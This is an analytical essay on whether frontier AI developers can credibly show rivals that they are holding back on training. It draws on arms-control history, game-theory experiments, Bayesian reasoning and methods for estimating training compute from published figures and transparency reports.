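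The gap between the two limits depends on what inspectors must look at and what else is kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into bombs. Producing the material takes a few large plants that work slowly. Turning it into bombs is a small job that a country could do at any of its military bases, so inspectors would have to visit many of them. A restriction on very large training runs resembles the first ban, since such runs occupy thousands of chips for weeks. A restriction on using AI to improve AI is more like the second, since the work may consist of many small experiments, and records that show an experiment's purpose will usually also show how it was done.

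Their main historical test is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. But it obstructed inspectors for years, and American officials took this as evidence that it still had weapons to hide.

Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's work, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The agency responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like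 these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

This is good evidence that a party with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection, but weaker evidence that the trade-off alone prevented an agreement. Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected, so Washington had reason to be suspicious whatever happened at the palaces. The paper also finds the trade-off in talks between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s and between the superpowers in the Cold War, which makes it less likely that Iraq was a special case.

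The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, so they should have been the neutral body that the previous view recommends. A rival's main worry about an auditor was that the developer might capture it, but an enemy of the developer might capture it too. A body that inspected every frontier company would hold secrets from all of them, making it an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service.

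But Saddam was protecting his own life and power, and a developer that refuses inspection may likewise be protecting only its market share. To defend secrecy on safety grounds, the developer has to show that other people would be in more danger if its secrets got out.

### Leaks

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave the main reason to think secrecy is safer. Suppose that making a very advanced AI safe takes six months of work that can't start until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a long lead can pause to do that work, but in a close race, pausing would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Publishing algorithms and code narrows the gap between competitors, so it can prevent a developer that would have paused from doing so.

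American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months. A developer three months ahead could wait the 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require and just avoid falling behind. But if proving that it was waiting revealed a method that saved its rivals a month, it would fall behind before the 90 days ended.

A developer trying to prove its restraint could easily end up revealing how to build stronger models. Suppose it releases a much better model and says that it has kept to an agreed limit on training compute. Its rivals suspect a secret training run. The most convincing answer would be to explain how it got so much more out of the same number of chips, but that explanation might be the most valuable thing it knows. If it shares this, every competitor can build a stronger model with the same amount of compute, including those that never accepted the limit.

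A developer can make this argument only if it would use its lead to work on safety. If it planned to use those months to release its next model sooner, it would be protecting its profits, and the public would have little reason to want its methods kept secret.

Bostrom does not defend secrecy in general either. He considers openness about safety techniques good almost without qualification, and welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance. He finds that openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He also favors letting outsiders supervise a project's plans, partly because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about performance. Most of what a rival needs to know about restraint concerns plans and conduct, so his argument supports withholding only the details that would reveal methods.

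A developer may also lose secrets that it never meant to disclose, because anyone with access to its systems could copy something, or could be bribed, threatened or hacked. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from American intelligence agencies. It also quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

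OpenAI disclosed in October that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), several former employees were not surprised, and staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. The case led researchers to conclude that AI companies need tighter controls on what their employees can access, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. Information can also leak through a company's products. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process that let researchers at the security firm Xint move reasoning traces (a model's written working) from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to train a copy of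 a rival's system.

None of these cases involved an outside evaluator. They show that frontier companies are targets and that their defences have gaps, which makes any additional access riskier, but they also suggest that evaluators would be a small part of the problem. If 2,000 employees can already reach sensitive systems, letting in 12 evaluators adds less than 1 per cent to the number of people who might leak. The risk could rise by more than that if evaluators can see the work of many teams while most employees see only their own, or if evaluators take notes back to an organization with weaker security. A company can reduce both risks by requiring evaluators to work on its machines and by checking their reports for secrets before publication, which is one legitimate use of a redaction right.

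Poor security weakens the case for secrecy in another way. Harack and colleagues point out that if an adversary's spies would already have learned everything an inspection might accidentally reveal, the inspection doesn't weaken security. A developer that has bad security and refuses inspectors could end up in the worst position, where a hostile government knows its methods but an honest rival doesn't know it has paused.

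### Telling honest secrecy from guilty secrecy

A developer that is secretly racing can give the same reasons for staying closed as one that is holding back. It can say that openness would provoke its rivals, help hostile states and expose dangerous methods to theft, and all of this may be true. Its rivals can therefore learn more from what it refuses to show them, and what it offers instead, than from the reasons it gives.

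A developer's refusal to disclose information is strong evidence that it is not restraining itself only when an honest developer would have had little reason to refuse. In an example with invented percentages, a rival is 60 per cent sure that a developer is restraining itself and asks to see its training code, but the developer refuses. If 90 per cent of honest developers and 95 per cent of dishonest ones would refuse this request, the rival's confidence should fall only to about 59 per cent. The rival then asks for the dates on which the developer finished its last three models, and the developer refuses again. Past dates reveal very little, so perhaps only 10 per cent of honest developers would refuse, against 60 per cent of dishonest ones. The rival's confidence should now fall to about 19 per cent.

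Iraq shows how this test can fail. Its refusals were concentrated at the palaces and the security service, as one would expect from a frightened dictator with no weapons, but a dictator with weapons might have hidden them in the same places. Some American intelligence analysts noticed that fear for the regime could explain the obstruction, but they could not confirm this from the refusals alone.

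A developer can avoid putting its rivals in that position by storing evidence of its conduct separately from its secrets. One system could record which model ran on which chips and for how long, while another held the developer's code and research notes. Harack and colleagues similarly advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where they can. A developer that mixes the two kinds of record and then refuses to open either because of the secrets has created much of its own difficulty.

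A company's other behaviour should also fit its excuse for secrecy. A company that fears provoking a race would be quiet about its capabilities, yet frontier developers advertise their test scores with nearly every release. A company that boasts about a model's performance in its marketing can hardly claim that revealing how long it waited before using that model would be dangerous. If a company says it is closed for safety reasons, it should at least share its safety techniques, which rivals could use without gaining much speed.

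When a developer rejects a method of verification to protect its secrets, the most useful evidence of its honesty may be that it proposes another method. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections of medium-range missiles in 1987 only after the Americans had designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. An honest developer has a strong interest in finding a similar method, because it could then gain its rivals' confidence and keep its secrets. A dishonest developer would lose from such a method, so it has reason to object to every proposal.

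Many of a developer's secrets lose their value within a year or two, as competitors discover the same methods or better ones. A developer that can't safely open its records today could therefore commit to giving them to an inspector in 18 months. The records would come too late for a rival that has to decide now whether to hold back, but the commitment would be some evidence of restraint. A developer that was secretly racing would have reason to refuse, since the records would expose it, though it might still agree if it expected to have won by then.

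## Whether restraint that cannot be checked can give rivals assurance

If a developer keeps its records closed, its rivals can judge its restraint only by what it says and what they see it do. If neither gives them assurance, even an honest developer with good reasons for secrecy cannot reassure anyone.

### What a promise tells a rival

In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann examined a game with the same scores as the assurance game set out earlier, and asked what one player learns when the other promises to hold back. A developer scores more if its rival holds back, whether the developer itself holds back (9 instead of 0) or presses ahead (8 instead of 7), so in both cases it wants the rival to believe its promise. Since a developer that plans to press ahead would make the same promise as one that plans to hold back, the promise doesn't help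 the rival tell them apart. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate in this game "conveys no information about what the players will do".

But a developer that plans to hold back gains 9 points if its promise persuades the rival, while one that plans to press ahead gains only 1 (or 3 in the prisoner's dilemma version). If the second developer would lose more than that by lying, for instance through lawsuits or resignations, it would have no reason to lie. Aumann's argument therefore depends on lying carrying almost no penalty.

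The economist Joseph Farrell found the argument compelling when the speaker has already chosen a move, but less so when the speaker talks first and chooses afterwards. A speaker who expects the rival to believe the promise does best by keeping it, because holding back then scores 9 instead of 8. But this depends on the speaker expecting to be believed, and the rival will believe the promise only if it expects the speaker to keep it. Theory alone can't settle whether people would form these expectations, so economists tested it in the laboratory.

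Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. In each of ten rounds, he paired them anonymously with new partners. One member of each pair sent the other a written message stating an intended move, and then both chose their moves. In some sessions nobody sent messages, and in others the sender had to choose a move before writing the message. A further set of sessions used the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma.

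*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a similar experiment with 160 people in Manchester, but both partners announced their intentions simultaneously by computer. Half the sessions used scores to which Aumann's argument applies, with the same threshold of 7/8. The other half used scores that removed the motive to lie, because a player who pressed ahead earned the same whatever the partner did. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which both players held back.

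| Experiment | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Charness, message before choice | 16 | 86 |
| Charness, choice before message | 16 | 38 |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | not tested | 2 |
| Clark and colleagues, with a motive to lie | 5.5 | 18.5 |
| Clark and colleagues, with no motive to lie | 2 | 70 |

The Manchester results are close to what Aumann expected. When both partners promised to hold back, both did so 137 times out of 148 if they had no motive to lie, but only 32 times out of 130 if they had one. In the sessions with a motive to lie, messages also raised the share of pairs in which one player held back while the other pressed ahead, from 27 to 47 per cent. For AI developers, this would mean careful companies more often losing their position to less careful ones.

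People in Barcelona mostly kept their word, but in the sessions that used Aumann's own scores (multiplied by ten), they did so only slightly more often than was needed to make trusting them worthwhile. Senders who promised to hold back did so 79 times out of 89, or 89 per cent, and the threshold for their partners was 87.5 per cent.

The scores can't explain the difference between the two cities, because Charness also used the Manchester scores in Barcelona and 84 per cent of pairs held back. He suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that people may take a handwritten promise more seriously than a typed one, or that the two groups of students expected different things of each other.

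AI developers' situation resembles the less encouraging versions of the experiment. Several developers make announcements at once, and a company has often ordered chips and scheduled a training run months before it says anything in public, so it has largely chosen before it speaks. When senders in Barcelona had to choose before sending a message, the results varied by group. In one group of six, senders who promised to hold back had almost always chosen to press ahead, while in another, everyone promised to hold back and did. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the relevant results are worse. Senders in that version promised cooperation in 71 of their 90 messages and kept the promise 7 times.

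The players in both cities were students with a few pounds or pesetas at stake, and unlike developers, they knew one another's scores exactly. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that not knowing a rival's scores can cause a race that almost nobody wants. Suppose that 5 per cent of developers would race whatever the others did, and another 10 per cent are nervous enough to race if they see even a 5 per cent chance that a rival is racing. The chance of meeting a racer is then 15 per cent, which is enough to make some calmer developers race too, and so on. Under some conditions this continues until everyone races, even if the committed racers are extremely rare.

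Statements of intent that cannot be checked can still make an arms race less likely. In a simplified version of the model, a committed racer and a peaceful player both promise restraint, since each mainly wants the other side not to arm. A third, fairly aggressive type cares most about matching the other side. It announces that it will arm, because it prefers a certain race to not knowing what the other side will do. Since this type reveals itself, promises of restraint from the others become slightly more informative. If committed racers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero.

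Talk can calm rivals who are racing mostly from fear of one another, but it can't identify a rival that wants to win, because a committed racer may send the peaceful message too. In one of Baliga and Sjöström's historical examples, Hitler agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. The British government knew that it could not easily assess his true strength, but decided that trusting him was worth the risk.

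### How much evidence a rival needs

Bayes' rule can compare how much a promise and a check should each change a rival's confidence that a developer is restraining itself. A rival that is 60 per cent confident starts with odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Its new odds are the starting odds multiplied by how often restrained developers would produce the evidence, divided by how often cheats would.

Suppose a developer thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to restrain itself. The rival announces that it is doing so. If cheats would make the same announcement equally often, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 60 per cent. Now suppose the rival passes a check that 95 per cent of restrainers and 20 per cent of cheats would pass. The ratio is 4.75, the odds rise to about 7.1, and confidence rises to about 88 per cent:

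(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.57 / 0.65 ≈ 0.877.

That is just over the threshold of 87.5 per cent. If 25 per cent of cheats could pass, confidence would reach only 85 per cent, and the developer should keep racing.

How good the evidence must be depends on how much the developer trusted its rival to begin with.

| Starting confidence | Ratio needed to reach 7/8 |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 16.3 |
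| 50 per cent | 7 |
| 60 per cent | 4.7 |
| 80 per cent | 1.75 |

At 80 per cent, fairly weak evidence is enough, and a promise might be enough if cheats were a little reluctant to make it, but at 30 per cent even the check in the example is far too weak.

An honest company can also fail a check. In the example, 5 per cent of companies that are holding back fail, and a failure cuts a rival's confidence in the company's restraint from 60 per cent to below 9. An honest developer might reasonably ask for a second test before its rivals act on the first result.

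Weak evidence can add up. Three independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.7 each are slightly stronger together than the single check. Statements from the same press office are not independent, so rivals who can't inspect a company need evidence from different sources. The company's sacrifices, past conduct and staff might provide it.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a party would lose too much by taking if it lacked the intention it claimed. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled how costly such a signal must be, using two states that play first for small stakes and then for large ones. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out and tested his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. If the small stakes are too low, a hostile state will cooperate in the first round to exploit its partner in the second. If they are too high, even a well-meaning state won't dare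 to cooperate first. Kydd showed that some level in between always works, however little the two states trust each other at the start.

To try the idea with the scores used so far, let *t* be the probability that the rival is sincere, and let *a* be the size of a first step as a share of the full game. Both sides will hold back in the full game only if both took the first step. A cheat is a developer that has prisoner's dilemma scores and so gets 10 by exploiting a partner.

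- A sincere developer loses *a*(7 − 8*t*) points on average by taking the first step instead of racing, and gains 2*t* in the full game.
- A cheat loses *a*(7 − 6*t*) points by imitating it, and gains 3*t*.

With *t* at 60 per cent, the step distinguishes the sincere developer from the cheat only if it is worth between about 53 and 55 per cent of the full game. The cheat will imitate a smaller step, and the sincere developer won't take a larger one. If *t* is below about 58 per cent, no step can distinguish them.

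Kydd's result is more hopeful because in his model a cheat gains no more by exploiting its partner than a sincere player gains by cooperating. With AI, winning alone may be worth much more than slowing down together, at least to a developer that doubts the danger, in which case his guarantee does not hold.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates at Purdue University, who played for small sums. They secretly assigned each player either sincere or hostile incentives and told everyone the odds of meeting each kind. Sincere players made under 60 per cent of the cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest, a difference in the direction Kydd predicted. Second-round cooperation between sincere players was most common when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

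But the players cooperated much less than the model predicted. When they had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a sincere partner, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The level of trust at the start also mattered a good deal, though the model predicted that it would hardly matter. The experiment gave costly signals favourable conditions, since the players saw each other's moves at once and could not misread them.

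Rivals often can't see a developer's sacrifices, or can't tell why it made them. Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January might have been a sacrifice made out of restraint, but a technical fault would have caused the same delay. A sacrifice would be a clearer signal if rivals could see it and it had no other explanation. For example, a developer could let customers use data-centre capacity it had reserved for itself for six months. Even that would show only that the developer had less computing power, not what it was doing with the rest.

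A statement can be costly to make because of how others react to it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyses leaders whose statements move markets. If firms make expensive adjustments because they expect cooperation, a leader who means to cooperate can reveal it by saying so. By analogy, a developer that told investors to expect no new model for a year would see its share price fall or raise less in its next funding round. But this would happen only if investors believed the statement, and they may be no more able than rivals to observe its training runs.

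Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics with Aumann, studied how parties can gain by limiting their own options. The background paper to the prize notes that commitments that are easy to reverse will not win large concessions. Anthropic can end its 14-day limit whenever it likes, so the limit alone is unlikely to persuade a rival to make a large concession.

### Reputation and whistleblowers

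A developer that deals with the same rivals for years has a reason to keep its word, because a reputation for honesty will be useful later. But it can earn that reputation only if rivals learn what it did. Feltovich reports a trust-game experiment in which an investor decides whether to give money to someone who could keep all the returns. Some investors received a message from that person, some saw the person's previous decision, and some got both. Seeing the previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while messages had little effect.

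Reputation therefore still depends on checking. Rivals can check later, and perhaps check only a few past promises, but somebody must eventually compare what the developer said with what it did. OpenAI's September pause could improve its reputation only among people who believe its account of the pause.

A reputation is also worth keeping only while it will still be useful. A developer that expects to be in the same position in five years would lose a lot if it were caught breaking its promises. It has much less to lose if it thinks the next two model generations will decide the race, which is also when its rivals most need its restraint. A good record on small promises isn't enough to assure rivals either, because a developer that plans to cheat later would keep those too, as many of the hostile players at Purdue did.

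Whistleblowers can reveal a training run that a company keeps secret. Suppose 200 employees know about the run, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. A year of silence would then raise a rival's confidence in the company's restraint from 60 to about 92 per cent, which makes it better evidence than the check in the earlier calculation. But the result depends almost entirely on the 1 per cent figure, which nobody knows. If the figure is 0.1 per cent, silence raises confidence only to about 65 per cent. A company that cheats can also reduce the chance of exposure by telling fewer people.

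Employees of AI companies may not report a breach. Many own shares that would lose value if it became public, and some may not recognize the breach. An engineer asked to run experiments on a new model in its second week may not know that the company promised to wait, or may accept a manager's word that the work counts as safety research. But staff move between the frontier companies, and those who signed the July letter were willing to disagree with their employers in public. OpenAI's pause stayed secret for about two months, which suggests that staff can keep major news inside a company for a while, though a worried employee would have much less reason to reveal a pause than a secret race.

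### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when President Nixon's advisers saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes founded in the early 1970s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about that explanation for more than a decade because none could inspect the plant.

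Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet programme, but Western governments got their first detailed account of it from a senior insider only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The case shows how far wrong a calculation like the one about 200 employees can go when the people involved are afraid or believe the other side is cheating too, although a police state can silence its scientists in ways a Californian company can't.

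Many people in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the United States was secretly running one too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found them disused or converted. The United States had by then been holding back openly for 22 years, by presidential announcement and under a treaty. This had not convinced Alibek, one of the people whose work most depended on knowing whether an American programme existed, but a visit of a few days did.

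Inspections in the 1970s might not have stopped the Soviet programme. Some Soviet officials may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and inspectors might have missed the weapons work, since the same fermenters can make vaccines or anthrax. But American restraint without inspections did not reveal the Soviet breach or remove one of the reasons for it.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat, and would put at risk its work on defences against biological weapons and the confidential information of its drug and biotechnology companies. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspectors would need to see more than a country can safely show.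 In terms of the earlier calculation, American officials thought that cheats would pass the check nearly as often as honest states. Supporters of the protocol could answer that the convention had no check without it.

Small-scale AI research is similarly hard to inspect, though very large training runs are harder to hide.

### Medium-range missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 took the opposite approach. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases, see the missiles destroyed and keep a permanent watch outside one missile factory. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet, and each had good reason to think the other had destroyed its share.

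The treaty required both inspections and a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement. Inspections made it possible for people who distrusted that leader to accept the treaty. The US Senate, where many members were deeply suspicious of the Soviet Union, approved it 93 to 5.

The treaty's inspection rights lasted 13 years and ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began testing a prohibited cruise missile later that decade. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the charge and replied that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Sokov and Potter (2018) wrote in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the treaty was increasingly likely to collapse under these accusations. In January 2019, Russia showed foreign officials the missile's launch canister, but the United States stayed away because looking at a canister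 would not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

The United States had discovered the breach with its own intelligence, without inspectors. This did not save the treaty, because no American response brought Russia back into compliance, and without inspections the two governments could not even agree on the facts.

The Russian display is similar to a developer choosing its own evidence. Russia volunteered real information, but none about the disputed point.

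### The initiatives of 1991

The best historical evidence that restraint can spread without checks comes from the last months of the Soviet Union. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for battlefield use) from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, President Gorbachev announced similar steps, and President Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

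These Presidential Nuclear Initiatives had no legal force, and the two countries did not agree to inspections or data exchanges. Even so, Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that they led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals up to that time. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) adds that the total American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

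How completely the two sides kept their promises is still uncertain. Corin cites estimates by Joshua Handler, a Princeton researcher, that the Soviet Union had between 15,000 and 21,700 tactical weapons in 1991 and that Russia had 3,590 ten years later. The gap between the low and high Soviet estimates is almost as large as the whole American tactical arsenal of 1991, which Handler put at 7,165. The American records are confusing too, because the United States promised to eliminate all 850 of its Lance missile warheads, but documents released later showed that it had dismantled 1,170. The lack of reliable data led to repeated suspicions and occasional accusations that one side or the other was not complying.

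It is also unclear how much of the reduction in weapons the initiatives caused. The American Joint Staff had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which were expensive, prone to trouble, and largely obsolete because conventional weapons had become more accurate. Alexei Arbatov, a member of the Russian parliament, said in 1999 that the Russian weapons were due for dismantling anyway. A failed coup in Moscow that August gave Bush his most urgent motive, because it left him unsure who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. The Soviet military shared this worry and had already moved many tactical weapons back to Russia.

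Both governments therefore had reasons to withdraw the weapons whatever the other did. If holding back alone scored 7 in the assurance game instead of 0, the expected score would be 7 + 2*p* for restraint and 7 + *p* for pressing ahead, where *p* is again the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint would then be the better choice at any level of trust above zero. Bush was in roughly this position and needed very little assurance from Gorbachev, so the case can't show that an unverified promise gives a rival much assurance.

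Similarly, Nixon could give up US biological weapons in 1969 without inspections because the United States didn't think it needed them, and the country remained safe even though the Soviet Union cheated.

### How AI developers compare

Unverified restraint has worked, then, when being wrong about a rival would not have been disastrous. Both governments in 1991 kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so a hidden stock of artillery shells would not have decided a war. They had also agreed to inspections of other weapons. Under the INF Treaty, each had inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, and in July they had signed START, a treaty on long-range weapons with extensive inspections. A side that cheated on tactical weapons would still have been unable to hide much of the rest of its arsenal.

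AI developers have no comparable reserve and don't already inspect one another. How much this matters depends on what they are promising. A 14-day wait puts so little at risk that a developer only 60 per cent sure that its rival will keep its promise can match the wait on the rival's word alone. A company that refuses to try a short wait because it can't inspect its rivals therefore has a poor excuse.

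A six-month pause is closer to the biological case. The gain from cheating could be large and lasting, much of the work can be done in secret, and each side has reason to suspect the other. A developer's staff are freer to talk than Soviet scientists were, and its largest training runs are harder to hide than a fermenter, so rivals would probably discover cheating in less than 17 years. But if a lead of a few months is decisive, they might still discover it too late.

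Kydd's model gives a reason to doubt that developers could get from the short wait to the long pause by keeping one small promise after another. If a sacrifice is small enough for an honest company to make on trust, a company that plans to cheat may also make it to appear honest. If all the companies kept to 14-day waits for a year, they would learn that their rivals can follow a procedure, but not much about which of them would stop a training run when stopping might mean losing the lead.

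## What published compute figures and transparency reports let outsiders check

A developer that has stopped a training run could try to show this by publishing figures, which requires no inspectors or treaty. The figure lawmakers use most is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### How outsiders estimate training compute

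One method starts from the model. A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, every active parameter (a number that training adjusts) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each of them, which makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

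A model with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, often around 40 per cent because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent, 20,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in total, and the same training run takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

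When a developer publishes enough to estimate compute by both methods, outsiders can check one estimate against the other. Meta did so in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model. It reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 31 million chip-hours at roughly 40 per cent utilisation, which gives 4.4 × 10²⁵. Interruptions and restarts could easily explain the difference. A developer that understated its run tenfold would also have to falsify the chip-hours, and someone who knew how much electricity the site used might notice.

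Outsiders usually have much less information. Suppose they know that a developer used 20,000 chips, but think utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent and the run lasted between 25 and 50 days. Their estimate then ranges from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives its highest confidence grade to estimates it expects to be right within about a factor of three. It has also estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace, a factor of three is eight to ten months of growth, which is longer than the lead one American developer usually has over the next.

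A rival looking for a breach has a worse problem, because both methods apply only to training runs it knows about. Suppose the developer owns 60,000 of these chips and publishes one run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, its chips could have done about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so the published run accounts for only 12 per cent of the total. The rest may have gone to customers, to experiments, or to a second run that the developer didn't mention. At the same utilisation, a developer with a million of these chips could complete the published run in about 17 hours.

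### What a compute figure leaves out

A developer that keeps a promise to hold its training compute constant for a year will probably still improve its models, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations. Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8.

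Outsiders also have difficulty counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. A full count has to include the attempts the model generates as well as the text it reads, and outsiders don't know how many attempts there were. They can see that the stage matters, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its capabilities index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI also estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier the same year. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger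 pretraining runs are what make models more capable.

Most of a developer's research compute may never go into a model it releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of its released models. AI systems now do a growing share of the research, and the computing power they use for it doesn't count toward any model's training compute. Anthropic's 14-day limit applies to this use, so the company could report the same training compute for its next model whether or not it had kept to the limit.

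A compute figure can therefore support a promise about compute, but it is weak evidence about pace. It is most convincing when a developer has too few chips for the forbidden run. If a company owned only 20,000 of the chips in the example, running them at full capacity for 90 days would yield less than 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so outsiders could tell without trusting the company that it hadn't trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that quarter. Frontier developers own far too many chips for outsiders to rule out a run this way.

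### What companies publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training tokens and compute, so anyone could confirm with simple arithmetic that the three matched. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size and compute, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI's database relies on estimates for most of the leading closed models released since then, and has no compute figure for some. Meta's Llama 3.1 figures were easy to check, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the company issued no technical report for Llama 4.

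*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, nine of them about compute. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies disclosed least about. The index changed many indicators and added companies between the two editions, so part of the fall may come from stricter criteria. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, which still ranked in the top three, reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

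Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one. The top score, 95, went to IBM, which isn't competing at the frontier and so has little restraint to prove. The index also measures only whether a company discloses information, not whether it is accurate. A developer could raise its score considerably without telling its rivals anything they could use.

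Companies also publish the conditions under which they would halt development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers and finds such conditions in eight. A rival can learn from these policies what should trigger a pause, but needs test results that the company holds to tell whether a model has met the conditions. The company can also rewrite the conditions, as Anthropic did two months after METR's review.

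### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, a measurement that frontier developers had almost never shared. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and is low if the model gave a high probability to the text that actually came next. Pachocki admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

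Loss has an advantage over compute because better algorithms lower it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, preferred loss to compute alone for roughly this reason. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) collects this reaction and others.

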